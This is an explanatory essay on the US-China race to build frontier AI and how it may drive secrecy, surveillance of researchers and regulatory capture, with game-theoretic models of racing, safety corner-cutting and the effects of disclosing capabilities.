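# How competition between states over frontier AI shapes secrecy, surveillance and regulatory capture

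## What is meant by a race between states, secrecy, surveillance and regulatory capture

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. Many politicians and company executives describe the United States and China as racing to build such models first. Such a race could lead governments and companies in the racing countries to hide more of what they know about the technology. Governments might also keep a closer watch on the people and machines that produce it, and might regulate the companies they depend on more leniently, until the industry in effect writes its own rules.

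### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers make such a model by passing enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, rather than by writing its rules by hand. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units are connected. The trained model consists of these numbers, so whoever copies them has the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which nobody can recall. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

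Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and few organisations can pay that. The research group Epoch AI lists the frontier developers with the most resources as OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all American or American-owned. AI development as a whole is concentrated in a handful of countries, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of the rest. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for AI. On hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to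 seven months earlier.

The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, ran it through the army and owned the atomic bombs it produced in 1945. With frontier AI, companies hold the money, the computers and most of the expertise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also found that even the "sovereign AI" projects that other governments support in their national interest appear to belong mostly to companies. A government that wants to use a frontier model, or learn what it can do, usually has to ask the company that made it.

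### What makes a competition a race between states

States are in a race when their governments believe that reaching some level of AI capability before a rival will bring a large advantage, and act on that belief. Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no common definition, and its editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

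Karl Mueller, one of the contributors to that volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. States can be in a race even if the advantage they seek turns out not to exist. But a state is not racing if its president declares a race without changing any policy.

Companies also race each other for customers, investors and staff, but a national regulator can impose the same safety test on every company in its market, so that none falls behind by taking it. States have no such authority over them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, starts from the premise that without a central authority, each state relies on its own strength and tries to preserve its power relative to others.

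In ordinary trade competition both sides can gain, since a country that loses its car industry can still import good cars, whereas in a race the rival's gain counts as a loss. For example, a trading nation sells its best AI chips to whoever pays, while a racing nation keeps them from its rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has allowed the chip maker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which suggests that the United States has not consistently behaved like a racer. The existence of a race is also disputed. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the analyst Paul Scharre sees something closer to a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

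### Secrecy

Information about frontier AI can be a company's trade secret, a state's classified information or a secret rule, and each is hidden from different people.

A trade secret protects training methods, data or test results from competitors, and the company may disclose it at any time. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that frontier laboratories have stopped reporting how many parameters (roughly, weights) their models contain. A company can also use a new model internally before the public knows about it, a practice known as internal deployment.

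Classification is a government's legal power to restrict information to people it has cleared. Researchers cannot decide for themselves whether to publish classified information. Trade secrets and classification can work against each other, because a company may keep a trade secret even from its own government, while classified information is shared with some officials but withheld from the public and most scientists who could check it.

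A secret rule is a standard that a government applies without letting the public read it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, provides for one by directing several departments to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold on that test. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models pass the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access, and the order expressly rules out reading its provisions as a licensing requirement. But the defence news site Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the assessment itself and may not learn the result.

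### Surveillance

State surveillance of AI research means a government's monitoring of AI researchers, laboratories, computing hardware or model use, at home or abroad. At home it is mostly counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, which includes vetting a country's own researchers. The motive is to keep other states from stealing AI technology. Miles Brundage judged in the RAND volume in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from doing so.

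States spy abroad to learn how far a rival has come or to steal what it has. Intelligence services could count missiles from the air, but Sarah Kreps observes in the same volume that progress in AI sits in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, where outsiders can hardly assess it. A developer can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

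Verification is monitoring that lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. It can use some of the same instruments as spying, but with the consent of the party being monitored. Measuring a data centre's electricity use, for instance, gives a clue to how much training goes on inside, and is espionage unless the owner has agreed to it. Consent may be hard to get. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, argue that military and civilian AI are so closely interwoven that inspectors would have to look deep into both military and commercial secrets.

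### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on those who make or enforce the rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires both parts of that definition, so the term excludes bad policies that no company sought and good policies that companies lobbied for.

Regulatory capture can leave rules too weak. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, in which companies save compliance costs by getting a rule softened or weakly enforced. Capture can also produce rules that shut out competitors, such as a licensing requirement, obtained by established companies, that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Foreign rivalry could be used to justify either kind. The rivalry argument, which holds that a country must not restrict its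 AI developers because a foreign rival would then get ahead, favours weak rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policymakers and industry leaders using this argument in the United States and, to a lesser degree, in China. A demand that only companies with costly security arrangements may train advanced models would tend to keep competitors out.

Neither outcome proves capture by itself. An official may reject a new rule because they have weighed the rivalry argument and found it sound, and if the official is right, the public has lost nothing.

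### An invented case

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its newest model can take over the control software of water-treatment plants, and that a cheap change in training produces this ability. If the laboratory publishes this, water companies can repair their systems and other scientists can check the result, but a foreign laboratory also learns the method. So it tells only the government. Officials classify the finding and begin to vet the researchers who know of it, some of whom are foreign citizens.

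Congress is debating a bill that would require every developer to test for such abilities before release. The laboratory's lobbyists argue that the delay would let China take the lead. The finding is the best reply to this argument, but most legislators have never heard of it. One decision about disclosure has thus led to secrecy and surveillance, and has made it easier for the company to defeat a rule that the public may need.

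### From belief to effect

The causal claim is that when a government believes it is in a race, it and the companies under it have incentives to hide findings, watch researchers and rivals, and avoid rules that slow them down, and that these incentives lead to secrecy, surveillance and regulatory capture. The strength of the incentives depends partly on decisiveness (how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning), enmity (how much worse a competitor finds a rival's success than its own) and the safety-performance trade-off (the choice between effort spent on making a technology safe and effort spent on getting it first). If safety work barely slows a competitor down, it has little reason to skimp on that work.

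Each link could hold or fail separately.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A government believes in a race | It gives up things it values, such as export sales, to gain or keep a lead | It talks of a race but trades, spends and regulates as before |
| The belief creates the incentives | Officials' internal papers give the rival as their reason | Officials who hold the belief draw the opposite lesson, and disclose their strength to deter the rival or share safety research with it |
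| The incentives produce secrecy | Laboratories withhold what would help a foreign state even where no business competitor could use it | Laboratories withhold the same things from domestic competitors, and did so before the rivalry grew |
| The incentives produce surveillance | Monitoring singles out frontier AI and grows with the rivalry | Monitoring only continues older programmes against spying in general |
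| The incentives produce capture | Companies press the rivalry argument, and rules move away from the public interest as a result | Officials opposed the rules already, or had good evidence that the argument was true |

The row on capture has the most demanding test. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest in terms that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. An industry's profit from a rule is weak evidence of capture, since it may profit by accident. The evidence on secrecy is mixed so far. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, but they also observe that it has not reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

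The main rival explanation is commercial competition. A company has reason to hide its training methods from domestic competitors even if it has no foreign rival. Bengio and colleagues list the incentive to keep information proprietary and the pressure to put speed before risk management among the field's ordinary institutional problems. Brundage likewise attributes the corner-cutting he saw in 2025 to fierce competition between companies. Outside testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

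Ordinary politics could also explain part of the pattern. Executive Order 14409 opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. A government with that view might spare AI companies from regulation even if China had no AI companies.

These explanations are easiest to separate when a company and its government have different interests. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, so a ban on those sales is hard to attribute to Nvidia's influence. Separating the explanations is hardest when a company invokes the rivalry between states for commercial ends. Policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that AI companies regularly tell American policymakers that regulation would make the country lose an "AI arms race" with China. Profit may be enough to explain why companies say this, but it does not explain why officials would be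 persuaded.

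## Whether states are racing, and what they expect from winning

Officials may be persuaded because the case for racing is coherent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 that American policymakers reportedly read. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He wrote that China was still in contention and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The White House's AI Action Plan of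 July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

The argument for racing has four premises: advanced AI will give its first owner lasting power, the rival is close, the rival will not stop, and being first is safer than being second. A government that doubts any of these has much less reason to hurry.

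### Lasting power

Proponents of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Once AI can do most work, including AI research, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster. In such an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could grow until no other country could match the leader's economy or armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds two conditions. The leap must be sudden, because other states could keep pace with gradual improvement. The leap must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate is very hard to dominate.

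A state that leads in AI may still be unable to overpower its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide progress into numbered capability levels, and suggest that a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one just behind it. States that fall behind can also steal the leader's model weights, distil its models or sabotage its data centres. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level holds off the best-resourced states. A Lowy Institute commentary draws a parallel with the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep its monopoly, and predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely behind any American superintelligence.

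Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think these objections settle the matter, because AI could also strengthen the leader's defences, and an intelligence explosion might open a wide gap before anyone could respond. But they argue that such rapid change would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control of the systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

### A close rival that will not stop

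Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then corrected himself and said China was "nanoseconds behind". Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*, notes that Huang may have an interest in saying so. But the best Chinese models also score only slightly below the American ones on tests.

Chinese developers have kept up with far less money. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) has raised about $2 billion, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for this year at $650 billion. If a follower can stay within months of the leader for a fraction of the money, first place is worth little unless a lead of a few months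 is enough to win everything, as people who expect an intelligence explosion believe.

The claim that China will not stop is the most disputed of the four, partly because it can mean two things. One is that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, rejects this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His shorter article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

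Chinese policy documents largely support his view. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's fullest statement of AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require.

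The other meaning is that China intends to lead in AI and will keep developing it whatever the United States does. This is much harder to dismiss as fiction. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba talk about AGI, and Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

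The evidence against a Chinese race to AGI comes from fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. The Transformer article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, although Katzke and Futerman think foreign governments would easily spot the data centres it would need.

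### Whether first place is the safer place

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when AI development reaches its most dangerous stage, work on alignment (making systems do what their designers intend) and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Other supporters of racing add that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slower development would also slow safety work.

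Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn of danger, and a warning is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Rendall and colleagues question whether an American government would use its lead for safety at all, since they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's plan also fits poorly with the premise that China is close, because a narrow lead leaves little time for safety work.

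Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the beliefs behind the race make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would put every other state at the winner's mercy, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If progress came suddenly enough to give such an advantage, developers would have the least time to make sure they could control the system. And if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, after building the system in a hurry, in secret and without public input.

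This is a strong reason to want no state to race, but it does not show that a state should hold back while its rival continues. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the risk that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. If the United States considers both outcomes equally ruinous, it will go ahead.

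### The outcomes compared

Whether it makes sense for a state to hold back thus depends on what the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the outcomes for two states that can each race or refrain. They start with the view of those who favour racing, then revise it in three steps. The numbers show only the order in which a state prefers the outcomes.

| Outcome for a state | Case for racing | Greater dangers | Smaller prize | Benefits of cooperation |
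|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing raises a state's payoff from 3 to 4 if its rival refrains, and from 0 to 2 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both refrained.

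The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, to reflect the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. Racing is still the better choice against a racing rival, because refraining is worth 0. The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, to reflect doubts about whether the winner could dominate others. A state now does equally well by racing or refraining if its rival refrains, so racing is still never the worse choice.

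Only the last revision changes this, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks and bring benefits of its own. Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. This is a trust dilemma, in which both sides want mutual restraint but neither will hold back without confidence that the other will too. The whole case against racing therefore depends on the value of an agreement between rivals, and the two authors decline to estimate how likely such an agreement is. Someone who thinks that neither side could check the other's compliance might well return the value to 3.

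How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how much it would gain from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

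### When a self-interested state prefers a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish state chose to stop racing. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Even if both pause, one eventually wins, so the model describes a safety delay rather than a permanent ban.

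A safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser does as well as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. The winner's system is safe if it paused, but if it raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose C, measured relative to the value of a safe victory.

Racing also speeds a state up by the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability. How much this matters depends on the gap between the two states and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, even a small lead usually decides the race. With σ at 0.1, a state raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent if it races while an equally capable rival pauses.

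Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and to pause even though its rival is racing when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

Both thresholds rise with the size of the winner's advantage. They also rise with a state's chance of losing, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from extra speed. The 1 at the end accounts for the winner also losing its prize in a catastrophe. The formulas give the following values of C.

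| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader, 0.2 ahead, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | At any cost | 1.4 |
| Follower, 0.2 behind, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The two equal states in the first row both race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they consider it more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, in which a joint pause and a mutual race are both stable.

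A clear lead can make a joint pause harder or easier, depending on C. If C is 3, two equal states could keep to a joint pause, but a follower 0.2 units behind would keep racing while the leader paused. If C is 5, the unequal states would both pause without needing to trust each other, while equal states would still need that trust.

A government that took human extinction seriously could easily put C above 8.9, so on these assumptions it would stop even if its rival did not. But the assumptions are somewhat doubtful, because the model ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken, so no state can race both quickly and fairly safely. The model also leaves out elections and domestic politics, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge.

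What matters in practice is how much harm leaders believe a catastrophe would do, and Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates are rising. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Two members of the team also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The academic case against racing comes from a fairly small group of people. Leonard Dung, for example, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the article by Rendall and colleagues as well as this paper.

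### What Washington and Beijing say and do

Biden's officials acted more as if they were in a race than Trump's have. They restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, giving up sales to preserve a lead. Key members of the administration grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Trump's officials talk at least as much about a race, but they often mean a contest for customers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China makes sense if the aim is to sell American technology, but much less sense if the aim is to reach superintelligence first. Trump himself still speaks of a single contest. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER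 WINS AI, WINS!"

Beijing has focused on using AI across the economy. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would have trouble copying the American strategy even if they wanted to. Transformer cites Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who thinks Beijing's approach suits the country's strengths in industry and data.

The two governments have also begun to talk. In spring 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they were considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. After Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree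 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A channel for communicating about incidents could help build trust, but a moratorium would need much more, starting with limits on development and a way to check them.

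### How a false belief has real effects

In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief is enough to start a race. Suppose each government would hold back if it expected the other to, but Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing never will. Washington races, Beijing follows, and the belief becomes true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy, and there is at least anecdotal evidence of the first steps. The AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, came out around the time of an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in the city for the conference, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

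The domestic effects of racing do not depend on how China reacts. An official who believes that one training method could decide the balance of power has reason to classify it, even if no Chinese laboratory wants it. Suspicion of foreign spies is enough to justify vetting researchers, even if none of them is a spy. A legislator who thinks that a few months' delay could be fatal will vote against requiring a safety test that takes that long, which is one reason companies find it useful to talk about a race when they lobby.

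Such a belief is also hard to correct once governments have acted on it. Classification keeps the evidence from most of the people who could challenge it, and leaves officials more dependent on agencies and companies that may gain from the alarm. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. If China responded by hiding more of its own research, American officials could easily take that as proof that they had been right.

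## Whether secrecy about capabilities makes a race safer

Secrecy can lead states to overestimate each other, but it can also make a race safer. A state that does not know how close its rival is may cut fewer corners on safety than one that knows its rival is close behind. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out which effect is stronger.

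### A race in which teams can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

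The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so skimping rarely changes the result. If µ is 0.5, a team that skimps can overtake any team that does not.

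Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth es more to it than a loss, so this raises its expected payoff by εes/µ. But its AI also becomes less safe in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

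If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

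The following formulas give the risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | Applies when |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en (otherwise the risk is 0) |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Their own capability | (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) | µ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ < e |
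| Every team's capability | (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 | µ ≥ e |

### Two worked examples

In a race between two teams (n = 2) with the greatest possible enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of µ = 2, the danger rises as the teams learn more about capabilities. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, µ/(en) is 1, so both choose complete safety and the risk is 0. If each knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/2. The more capable team wins, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. That lead exceeds 1 in only a quarter of races, and the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

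Now let e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5. Teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = 0.5, so the risk is 0.50. Teams that know only their own capability choose s = c/1.5. The more capable team has an average capability of 1/3, so its average safety is 0.22 and the risk is 0.78. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is twice its lead over the other team. That lead averages 1/6, so the risk is 0.67. The risk is still lowest when teams know nothing, but it is now lower when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

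Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous depends on µ, because the winner takes risks for different reasons in each case. A winner that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. A winner that knows both capabilities takes risks when the other team is close behind. If µ is large, two teams are seldom both weak but can easily be close together, so public knowledge is more dangerous. If µ is 0.5, every team is weak, since complete safety would take a capability of 1.5. Teams that know only their own capability then always skimp on safety, whereas a leader that knows the size of its lead may be able to take some care.

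Lower enmity also favours public knowledge. When e falls from 1 to 0.5 with public knowledge, the leader's safety doubles for any given margin (up to the maximum), because the runner-up has less reason to overtake. With private knowledge, safety rises by only a third. But if µ rises to 2 while e stays at 0.5, the risks are 0, 0.19 and 0.23, and private knowledge is again safer than public.

### When a small lead may not decide the race

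The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck back in. Two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety as before, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The parameter m measures the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win. A side with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

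Revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from haste and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover that they are nearly level, both drop their precautions. In the first worked example, when the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the risk is 55 per cent while each state knows only its own capability and 20 per cent once both are public. When they are 1.8 and 1.6, making them public raises the risk from 10 to 80 per cent.

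Which effect is stronger overall depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. A little extra performance changes the odds most when states know they are level. As m falls, it improves their odds much less, so they quickly become cautious again. A state that knows only its own capability may be well ahead or well behind, so its odds depend less on m and its behaviour changes more slowly.

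Secrecy may help only a little, even in a very decisive race. If the higher score always wins and µ and enmity stay the same, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is private or public. Decisiveness does more harm, because it nearly always raises the risk, whatever the states know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In one, revealing that the race was close sped it up. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite as urgent, but he made it a priority after the launch showed that the Soviets were ahead. The United States put up its own satellite four months later.

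The missile race is supposed to show the opposite danger, that of hiding a wide gap. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But by their own figures, the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which casts doubt on this. With only one case for each situation, it is also hard to separate the effect of information from that of hostility.

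### Agreeing to slow down when progress is hidden

In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and cannot make agreements with the others. But if rivals want to slow down together, each needs information about whether the other has done so. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied this problem in two papers in 2026. They model companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each develop a technology at full speed until they decide to stop for good. As long as either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the danger is high enough, the firms face a trust dilemma.

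If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither races forever, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Beyond a certain average delay, the firms can keep each other racing forever, which makes disaster certain, even though both would be better off stopping together.

That critical delay can be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time measured in years, firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and a race ends in disaster after one year on average. Endless racing can then continue only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Slow news alone is therefore a weak obstacle to stopping when the danger is this great and each firm knows that the other is rational.

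Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, and gives it only an 8 per cent chance of being rational. With the same numbers, the outcome depends on how fast news travels:

| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Both may stop at once, though both may also race forever |
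| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both always race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | One can afford to stop first and wait for the other to follow |

Increasing transparency makes a race more dangerous at first, and safer only once news of a rival's actions travels very fast. Faster news makes it less risky for a firm to keep racing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for this, neither stops. When news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. If each firm thinks the chance that the other is rational is below about 5 per cent, no speed of news is enough to make stopping first worth the risk. The exact figures assume an extremely dangerous technology, but they show that a modest increase in openness between distrustful rivals can make a race more dangerous.

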